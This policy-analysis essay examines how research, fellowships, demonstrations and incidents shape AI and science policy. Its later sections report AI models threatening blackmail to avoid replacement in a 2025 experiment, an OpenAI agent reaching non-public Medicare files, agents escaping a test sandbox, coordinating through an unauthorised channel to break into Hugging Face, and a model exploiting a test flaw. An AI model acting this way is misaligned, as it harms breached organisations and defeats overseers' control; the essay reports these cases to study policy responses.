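Benson-Egglenton and Flinders (2025), in *Understanding the dynamics of research policy fellowships*, evaluated the ESRC's first group of fellows. The scheme cost just over £2.5 million including the hosts' share, or a little over £100,000 per fellowship. Fellows spent up to three months agreeing a project with their hosts, rather than arriving with a research proposal. They then spent six to twelve months working in the department and up to three months sharing what they had learned.

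The evaluators interviewed 18 fellows and 11 people from the host teams. Some fellows described fairly direct effects. Their work supported new agreements with foreign governments and was cited in Parliament in favour of a policy change, and one product was an online tool that any Whitehall department could use. Most influence was less direct. The greatest compliment one fellow received was a colleague's remark that most of the analytical teams the fellow had worked with now "asked better questions". This is an unusually clear example of conceptual use, and the fellow knew of it only because the colleague mentioned it.

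Staff turnover threatened to undo much of the fellowships' benefit. One fellow's manager changed the week before the fellowship began. Four of the 28 officials whose names the ESRC gave the evaluators had already left their departments. When an official who has learned to ask better questions moves, they may take the habit to a new team, but their old team loses it and the fellow loses a contact.

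Fellows also could not always say what they had done, because many worked on confidential subjects. One declined to take part because her department would allow only written answers that it had approved. The missing cases may therefore include some of the most important ones, as well as some where nothing happened.

The later UKRI scheme had similar results. Morris and Tofts held focus groups with 32 of its 47 fellows from the 2023 round and 21 officials from 15 host organisations. When they asked for a specific policy or decision that a fellowship had changed, many fellows said it was too early to tell or objected to the question. One said, "I was just part of that process, but probably not responsible for it." Hosts had shelved some of the work because of spending reviews and changes of priority.

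Morris and Tofts then compared what three of these fellows said in the focus groups with what they wrote in Researchfish, an online system where they must report results to their funder. The fellows called their influence diffuse and hard to attribute in the focus groups, but described definite contributions to policy in Researchfish. Several fellows admitted tailoring their accounts to fit the reporting system.

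The sample is only three people, and academics may be too modest in front of their peers. But they have an obvious reason to exaggerate on the forms, so estimates of research's influence based on official returns like these will probably be too high.

The evaluators had ties to organisations involved in the scheme. UKRI commissioned the evaluation. Tofts coordinates policy fellowships at University College London, which employed seven of the 47 fellows, and Morris was on secondment from the Welsh Government, which hosted three. These ties make their general praise for the scheme less convincing, but they make the evaluators' difficulty in finding direct effects on policy more convincing.

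Career records avoid the problem of flattering accounts, since anyone can check where a person works. In a Canadian study that Morris and Tofts summarise, researchers looked up 87 people who had held fellowships in health organisations. Thirty-seven per cent now worked in universities and 29 per cent in the public sector, and about a third held posts in more than one sector. Records like these show that people moved between sectors, but not whether any policy changed as a result.

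### Scientists in Congress

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has placed scientists and engineers in the federal government for more than 50 years. According to AAAS's *Program History*, 281 people held its year-long fellowships in 2024–25. The programme estimates in *Alumni Career & Peer Support Resources* that about half of each class stay in policy work afterwards and about a quarter return to their old field.

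In *Science communication in Congress*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023) tested whether science and engineering fellows in Congress use research differently from the staff around them. They interviewed 58 congressional staff who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 fellows who had finished a year in Congress between 2015 and 2019. They distinguished "substantive" use, when an office has yet to decide on a policy, from "strategic" use, when it is supporting or defending a policy it has already chosen. Strategic use is close to symbolic use.

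Staff found it harder to use science when making a decision than when defending one, probably because an office that has taken a side can usually rely on friendly advocacy groups for evidence. Staff lacked time, contacts and access to research, and what they did find was often hard to follow. Fellows met fewer of these obstacles.

*Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence-based policymaking* (2024), a summary for a journal's blog, reports that scientists working as fellows in congressional offices used science mostly to support settled positions, in almost exactly the same proportions as staff. The researchers had expected fellows to use it more often for decisions that were still open. A scientist who joins a congressional office seems to become better at the office's existing job, which is largely to explain and defend what its member already thinks.

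The finding that fellows look like everyone else may be the most informative result on fellowships. Two of the researchers have worked for AAAS, so they had no reason to want this result. Fellows are also volunteers who care about research, so selection should have made them look different. The comparison is still rough, because the team interviewed one group and surveyed the other, and both groups were describing their own behaviour.

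### Researchers who win office

Researchers who win elected office don't have to persuade a boss. In *A gestalt shift?*, three people who had studied how governments use evidence describe what happened when they were elected themselves.

One physiotherapist turned public-health researcher joined the city council in Preston, in north-west England, in 2022. She was used to asking which treatment or policy works, and was surprised by how rarely the question came up. Councillors mostly had to accept small, short-term grants for purposes such as tree planting or help with household bills, and had no time to investigate each one. On larger projects, such as a £45 million cinema and leisure complex, the council had made the main decisions years before she arrived. She needed to know instead whether the council's partners were reliable and whether the money was shared fairly across the city.

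The second sat on Edinburgh's council, where the evidence often existed but didn't reach him. One committee meeting had 23 items on its agenda. The main part of each report was supposed to fit on two pages, speeches lasted three to five minutes, and debates were limited to 40 minutes. In May 2024, councillors had to approve £500,000 to help people claim welfare payments they were entitled to. The report contained very little about why the plan should work. He asked officials before the meeting and learned that they had gathered and analysed a good deal of evidence, which neither the councillors nor the public had seen.

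A member of the Dutch parliament, herself an academic, prepared for weeks for a major debate on secure care for young people. Lobby groups sent her criticisms of the current policy along with proposals for changing it. Academics sent only criticisms, and these arrived the day before the debate, when most members had already written their speeches. Two days after the debate, the same academics published an article describing the alternatives she had wanted. She had not thought of asking them.

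Three people who chose to write about their experience can't represent all researchers in politics. But few politicians can have had more reason to look for research, and these three still used less of it than they expected. Their accounts suggest that a crowded agenda can keep even a willing, well-trained politician from using research. As a modest remedy, the Edinburgh councillor thinks every proposal there should have to state the evidence for it, just as it already has to state its effect on the climate.

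### Government bodies that test AI models

UK AISI and CAISI recruit people who can produce new evidence as well as interpret it. This is unusual, and expensive, because they can earn far more at AI companies. The British government has exempted AISI from the usual limits on civil service pay, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. AISI's early recruits included Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, from OpenAI. In the United States, the body that became CAISI recruited Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded a non-profit to study AI risk.

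The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its staff can brief ministers without first publishing a paper. They can also tell a developer about a weakness in a model before its release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither body can stop a release, and both depend largely on companies agreeing to let them test their models.

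Experts who join the government still work on what politicians choose. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and told it to concentrate on national security and American competitiveness.

AISI's work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model made by the American company Anthropic, shows how hard it is to measure such a body's influence. AISI evaluated the model in 2026, including its ability to carry out cyber attacks, so British ministers had evidence from their own staff and did not have to rely on Anthropic's account. That September, the government published an update on its AI policy that listed no bill on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The governing Labour Party had promised in 2024 to introduce binding rules for the companies that develop them.

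No new law visibly resulted from these evaluations, but they could have had other effects. Evidence that a model is good at hacking could lead officials to warn hospitals and banks, or lead the developer to add safeguards, and neither requires Parliament to act. Ministers may also have fully accepted the evaluations and decided that voluntary testing was working well enough. To tell these possibilities apart, an investigator would need the briefings that ministers received and the options they were considering before and after receiving them.

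The case counts against the idea that a government will legislate once it employs good enough testers. Britain has no frontier AI law that AISI's results could be used to update, so ministers who wanted to turn those results into legal duties would have to start from scratch, as American cities did when they created new letters rather than revising existing ones.

### Why Congress borrows its technologists

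The US Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee chairs. A board of about a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, had to approve each one. Congress abolished the office in the 1990s during Newt Gingrich's campaign for smaller government. It had cost $22 million a year, about $45 million in today's money.

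In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, set up a science and technology team to take over some of the work once done by the Office of Technology Assessment. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told the publication Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. Zach Graves, who argued with Kosar in 2018 for reviving the old office, thinks an equivalent would now cost nearly $100 million a year.

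That is very little by the standards of the federal budget, and Congress could pay for it at any time. Kosar says it hasn't because voters think Congress already has too many staff, so few politicians want to argue for more. Germany kept its equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT's release.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, says congressional staff come to him for help with the same problem: "my boss wants to do something on AI". Several private programmes try to provide this help. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places people with expertise in new technologies in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's organisation instead trains people who already work in Congress or the administration, and its programme for senior policymakers includes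 trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

There is little evidence on whether any of this has changed policy. For TechCongress, the clearest sign of success is an office keeping a fellow as permanent staff, which happened twice in the programme's early years. A permanent job suggests that the office found the fellow useful, but the fellow might have been useful for tasks other than shaping policy, such as writing speeches. A better test would compare the AI bills, questions and hearings of offices that had a fellow with those of similar offices that applied for one but didn't get one.

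### Who pays the fellows

Critics say that private funding for congressional fellowships gives funders influence over which issues Congress focuses on. Politico reported in 2023 that AAAS had placed a group of AI fellows in Congress with money from companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Google. Critics worried that these fellows might be too lenient toward the industry.

Politico had also reported that year that Open Philanthropy, a foundation that prioritises catastrophic risks from AI, was funding Horizon fellows in congressional offices and agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would draw attention to speculative disasters and away from harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination. Some people worried about catastrophe also favoured strict licensing rules, which the critics thought would protect the largest companies from competition.

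Horizon replies that fellows work for the offices that host them and that it does not tell them which policies to support. This answers the accusation that funders give orders, but a funder can also influence an agenda through the selection of fellows. Suppose that 50 well-qualified people apply, half concerned mainly with catastrophic risks and half with discrimination, and the programme chooses eight from the first group and two from the second. Congress will hear much more about catastrophic risks, even if all ten fellows are free to say what they think. To judge whether this happens, one would need to know the applicants' views as well as the fellows'. The host offices also choose whom to accept, which should limit the imbalance if they know what they want.

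Akerlof and colleagues' findings suggest that critics may overestimate fellows' influence. If science fellows mostly help offices support positions the offices already hold, a funder who hopes to redirect Congress may get poor value. But that study covered energy, environment and science policy, where many offices had long-established positions. An office that has only decided to "do something on AI" gives a fellow far more room to shape its position, so AI fellows may well have more influence than the scientists in the study.

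Kosar thinks private fellowships are broadly good, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asks why Congress depends on outsiders for expertise "when the legislative branch can just hire it itself".

Some American state legislatures have science fellows. California's legislature got its fellows in 2009 through the California Council on Science and Technology. The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation brought together a group of funders and provided a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million. Bruce Alberts, who backed the idea at the foundation, sat on the boards of both the foundation and the council (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). The state later contributed $30 million, which a former legislator who argued for the money credits to the fellows' work in Issues in Science and Technology's *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*. New Jersey's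 legislature pays for its fellows through a separate item in the annual budget, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Andrew Zwicker, a state senator and physicist, championed that programme.

Public funding removes the private funder's influence over which subjects get fellows. It gives some of that influence to legislative leaders, who can end the programme if they dislike the advice. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment suggests that this is a real risk.

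### Moving to and from AI companies

A researcher who leaves an AI company for government brings the same kinds of knowledge as one who leaves a university, and some that no academic has. They may know how the company trains its models and which safety tests it takes seriously rather than runs for show. But they may also own its shares, have friends there or hope to go back. Hammond gives the example of the chip maker Nvidia, which employs many of the people who best understand chips but has an obvious interest in the export rules for them.

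Conflicts of interest are sharpest on a secondment, because the person remains the company's employee. The British technology department encourages people in industry to spend a year in the public sector, and recruits some of its fellows through techUK, a trade association. It also supports the Alan Turing Institute's fellowship in open-source AI, to which Meta has given money. Meta releases some AI models for others to download and modify, so it benefits when governments favour open models. The subject of the fellowship therefore suits Meta, even if the fellows do excellent work that Meta has no influence over.

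A government official who expects to apply for a job at an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, even if the company has offered nothing. A record of the official's later career would show a move to the company, but not whether hoping for the job had affected any decision.

A legislature without its own technical staff still hears from AI companies. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, though much of the larger firms' spending concerned other subjects. A former company researcher who now works in government can at least tell legislators what a company briefing left out.

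Governments can require recruits from industry to sell their shares, keep them away from decisions about their former employers, and make them wait after leaving government before they take a job in the industry. Each rule makes recruiting harder, since many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that build them. A long ban on returning would deter a 30-year-old engineer much more than a professor close to retirement, so a government that relied on bans alone might end up with independent advisers whose knowledge was several years out of date.

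## Demonstrations, briefings and incidents as evidence of AI risk

Most legislators will never employ an AI researcher, but they might meet one for half an hour, watch a demonstration, or read that an AI system has broken into someone's computers. Outsiders learn about these encounters mainly from reports of individual cases in participants' own accounts, press coverage and official papers.

A case report can establish the order of events and the reasons officials gave. The order can rule out some explanations, since something a government learned in September can't be why it announced a bill in July. But a case report has no control group, so it can't show what officials would have done otherwise. For example, a senator who opens an inquiry two weeks after a damning investigation might have opened it anyway.

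### Meetings with congressional staff

In May and June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, an advocate for AI safety held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. The advocate later wrote that few offices had fixed views on AI and that many staff seemed keen to learn. Staff often asked whether there was draft legislation. Apollonio and Bero's interviewees had also said that research helps most once there is a proposal to assess.

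The advocate claimed only that staff thought about AI risk more and ranked it higher among their AI priorities. Even this is hard to verify. Someone else who had done similar work in Washington warned that congressional offices often hire people who are good at pretending to listen. A friendly meeting is therefore weak evidence of influence unless the office later acts, for example by asking for the text of a bill.

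The meetings also show little about how staff respond to the most alarming argument, that people could lose control of advanced AI, because the advocate usually listed it among other dangers. Unlike the email trial with state legislators, the meetings had no control group. In a better test, researchers would randomly choose which offices get a meeting, as Zelizer did with veterans' bills, and then look for changes in the questions their members ask and the bills they support.

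### How many policymakers have heard the case?

In 2026 the head of a European think tank that campaigns on AI risk claimed that most leading policymakers had never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He based this estimate on his own meetings, mainly in European and international institutions. He acknowledged that his organisation's work is to hold such conversations, which gives him a reason to think there are too few.

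Some data bear on the claim, though none test it directly. The United Nations received 1,534 written submissions for its Global Dialogue on AI governance. The think tank searched them for keywords and found that one mentioned "takeover" and fewer than 1 per cent mentioned existential risk. A critic then used a language model to search for ideas instead of words, and found that 108 submissions (7 per cent) raised loss of control or something similar. The think tank's head went back to the texts and counted about nine that mentioned extinction, permanent disempowerment or uncontrollable AI. The count therefore varies by a factor of 12 depending on the definition. The submissions came mostly from organisations, so they are a poor guide to what ministers have heard.

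By another count, about 40 members of the US Congress, or 7 per cent, had publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, and they were fairly evenly split between the parties. The same source put the number at "a handful" in early 2023 and said it was doubling every five and a half months, but these figures are inconsistent. Starting from four members, that rate would give more than 600 by mid-2026, and Congress has only 535. Growth from four to 40 implies that the number doubled about once a year.

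Public statements are also an imperfect measure of private conversations. A senator may have had several long discussions about catastrophic risk and decided that talking about it publicly would lose votes. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to survey a random sample of officials about who had raised the subject with them and what they remembered of the discussion.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI involving senior European Commission officials in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The count doesn't show what participants discussed, but it makes it more plausible that many officials had heard little from independent researchers about catastrophic risk.

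### What a demonstration can prove

A demonstration can make an abstract risk concrete. The think tank's head used an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 in his presentations to policymakers. Researchers gave AI models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. In many runs, models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and they knew of no model doing this in real use.

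One demonstration of unintended behavior is enough to refute the belief that AI systems do only what their makers intend. It is much weaker evidence of how often such behavior occurs, partly because the presenter chose the example.

A made-up example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. An unsafe model would misbehave in 20 per cent of test scenarios, and a safe one in 5 per cent. The presenter picks one scenario in advance, and the model misbehaves. By Bayes' rule:

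chance that the model is unsafe = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 31%

Now suppose the presenter privately tried 50 independent scenarios and shows the legislator one that went wrong. An unsafe model would almost certainly fail at least one of the 50, but a safe model would do so 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The calculation becomes:

chance that the model is unsafe = (0.1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.92) ≈ 11%

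A demonstration can look the same to a legislator whether the presenter tried one scenario or picked it from many, but in the second case the legislator should learn almost nothing from it. The same applies when a company shows only its model's good behaviour. Legislators can protect themselves by asking how many scenarios the presenter tried, or by choosing the task themselves.

Demonstrations can also fail to impress. A video of a new robot once astonished the think tank's head, but someone he showed it to thought the robot was slow and clunky. People who don't know what machines could do a year earlier may not see why a new ability matters.

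Briefings by well-known scientists depend more on the speaker's authority. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, privately briefed members of Congress in September 2026. The New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk the following month. Politicians may find it easier to admit ignorance in a private briefing, but outsiders can't check what persuaded them. Public hearings leave a better record, though politicians also use them to display positions they already hold.

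### Two breaches and what followed

Incidents avoid some of the problems of demonstrations because nobody stages them for legislators. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, was researching medical spending when it gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents in an internal security test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

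| | Medicare statistics site, Australia | Hugging Face, United States |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | May 2026: official advice on AI and outdated government systems | September 2024: OpenAI reports that a model exploited a fault in a security test |
| Officials' earlier position | 15 July: prime minister promises national AI standards, with a bill in early 2027 | 2025: Senator Hawley and a Democratic colleague propose compulsory testing of advanced models |
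| Breach | 18 June in the US, 19 June in Australia | July |
| OpenAI's disclosure | 10 September, by email to the agency concerned | Late July, in public |
| Investigation | 24 September: government starts a rapid review | 26 August: outside researchers publish an assessment |
| Legislature | 6 October: OpenAI testifies at a parliamentary hearing | 9 September: Hawley opens a Senate inquiry |
| Government response | 10 November: ministers promise a safety regulator and compulsory reporting | 29 September: president and six companies sign a voluntary accord |

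### From "low impact" to a promised regulator

Australia's response is unusually well documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. Nearly a month later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the site, at an address used for security tip-offs from the public. Staff read the email the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

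On 18 September, officials prepared a note for their minister that described the incident as "low impact" with no regulatory implications, but warned that the media might take an interest. Six days later, the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach, and his department, PM&C, started a review. Its *Terms of Reference* required officials to examine reporting duties, companies' obligations and whether existing penalties were adequate.

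Officials had probably not discovered serious damage in the meantime. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese still called the direct effects "minor" in November. He publicly complained that the agent had bypassed the site's restrictions and that OpenAI had taken far too long to tell anyone.

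The delay gave ministers a concrete argument for compulsory reporting. At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also said OpenAI would welcome a duty to report. The government depended on OpenAI for evidence of an attack on a government website, which supports Casper and colleagues' case for rules that make companies produce evidence.

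However, the breach can't be why Australia decided to legislate. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot* reports that Albanese announced the planned legislation on 15 July, eight weeks before OpenAI's email. The public was also already wary of AI, with 44 per cent of Australians seeing it as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity in an August poll cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

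The breach more plausibly changed what the law would contain. The July announcement concentrated on data centres, energy, copyright and jobs. Albanese planned to mention dangers including chatbots that harm children and AI used for propaganda, according to FBC News' *‘Getting this right’: Labor unveils blueprint for AI* (2026). In November his government promised a safety regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. It also agreed to consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model.

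The terms of reference support this interpretation because they directed the review to inform the new AI standards. But the July plan already covered national security, and Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year, so some safety duties might have appeared anyway. The Hugging Face breach was also public by then and could have led ministers to the same conclusions a little later.

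### Old advice becomes an order

In May 2026, before the breach, the Australian government issued an advisory under its Protective Security Policy Framework, warning agencies that advanced AI increased the danger from outdated systems and poor security. The advisory told agencies to deal with long-neglected security basics, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* (2026). The Medicare statistics site ran on one such outdated system.

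The advisory was mainly about attackers who use AI, rather than an AI company's own agent getting into a system by mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, came somewhat closer to that case by warning that badly governed AI systems could create new routes for attack through excessive access or automated actions. But it was advising organisations on the AI they used themselves.

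At the end of September, the Australian government ordered departments to urgently review their outdated systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). This is probably the clearest practical effect of the incident. Officials had known about the problem and published advice on it in May, but ministers made it urgent four months later, after one embarrassing incident. Some departments may already have been working on it, so the order doesn't show how much changed.

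The proposed reporting duty is less certain than the headlines suggested. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported in November that companies would have to report misbehaving models immediately. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), however, the review asked officials only to "consider" such reporting and set no start date. The government has not released the full review. The breach had changed the government's plans, but at the start of December 2026 the legislation was still due in 2027.

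### An outside investigation reaches the Senate

The Hugging Face breach also had a precedent in published research. AI researchers have long known that a system trained to score well may raise its score without doing the intended task, which they call reward hacking. When OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model had exploited a fault in a security test to get the answer in an unintended way. That incident did not extend beyond the test or lead to a Senate inquiry. The 2026 breach was both stronger evidence and more vivid, so the comparison can't show whether strength or vividness made the difference.

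Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) summarises their findings. More than 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main aim appears to have been to understand how the test was scored.

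Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, cited this assessment when he opened his inquiry two weeks after its publication. According to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*, he sent OpenAI 16 questions and said that "new, disturbing evidence" had prompted the inquiry. The timing and his stated reason suggest that the assessment influenced his decision to investigate.

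The assessment is less likely to have changed his opinion of AI, because he had already proposed compulsory testing of advanced models for loss of control. His use of the evidence on that question was probably symbolic. But the assessment also affected what he asked for. He noted that the investigators had been unable to query the model behind 95 per cent of the attack activity, and that OpenAI had redacted important details. Because the investigators disclosed these gaps, he could demand that the company fill them.

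Hawley also went further than the assessment by writing that OpenAI had known its agents were behaving badly and had let the tests continue. MeriTalk notes that the investigators did not determine when OpenAI learned of the behaviour. Hawley may have had other grounds, such as OpenAI's own report, but a reader of his letter could easily think that outside experts had confirmed his claim.

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, publicly resigned over safety the day before Hawley's letter. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that legislators were responding to him as well as to the breach. Hawley's letter also cited expert warnings about existential risk. Members of the House had been asking OpenAI for records since August, so Congress was paying some attention before the outside assessment appeared.

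The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into AI companies was reportedly under way before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. Someone who saw only the September headlines would probably have thought the breach led to both inquiries.

### Attention without a law

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that the inquiry would lead to a law. It noted that most AI bills had never reached a vote in committee and that OpenAI had been slow to answer earlier requests. The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Congressman Greg Casar complained that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access" was no substitute for publishing the records. He also pointed out that the investigators could not rule out errors in their own AI-assisted analysis.

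Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until a regulator had set safety rules, and Representative Casar agreed to sponsor the House version. OpenAI called for mandatory national requirements in the same week. That does not imply support for the bill, since a company can support regulation in general and oppose most of what a particular bill contains.

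On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which nobody can enforce in court. The accord shows that AI safety had reached the president's agenda. It is weak evidence that he had changed his mind about regulation, because a government can sign a voluntary agreement either because it takes a danger seriously or because it wants to reduce the pressure for a law.

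### A rare event in a very large number of runs

Neither breach shows how often AI agents behave this way. By the October hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about security incidents involving its agents. Its retrospective review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If there were two billion runs and 100 affected organisations, that would be one organisation per 20 million runs. The true rate could be higher, because the review was unfinished and its methods might have missed some incidents.

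Both the low rate and the large total matter for policy. An agent that breaks into an outside system once in 20 million runs is very unlikely to do so in any given task, but a developer that carries out billions of runs should still expect many break-ins. A regulator that considered only the rate would underestimate the problem. A vivid case gives officials neither figure. Even when they have statistics as well, they may remember the case and pay little attention to the statistics, as in the Chilean experiment with Jorge's hospital.

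One incident can also lead companies to discover others. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing past runs after the attack on Hugging Face. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar cases in Australia and told the parliamentary committee it had found none. A sudden cluster of reported incidents may therefore mean that agents have become more dangerous, that companies have started looking, or both.

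A vivid incident can narrow attention to its own type of harm. Australia's review was about cyber incidents because a cyber incident had prompted it, and officials thinking about a hacked website may give less thought to misuse in biology, where nothing comparable has happened. The recommendation to consider reporting "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents would extend the rules somewhat beyond the type of incident that prompted them.
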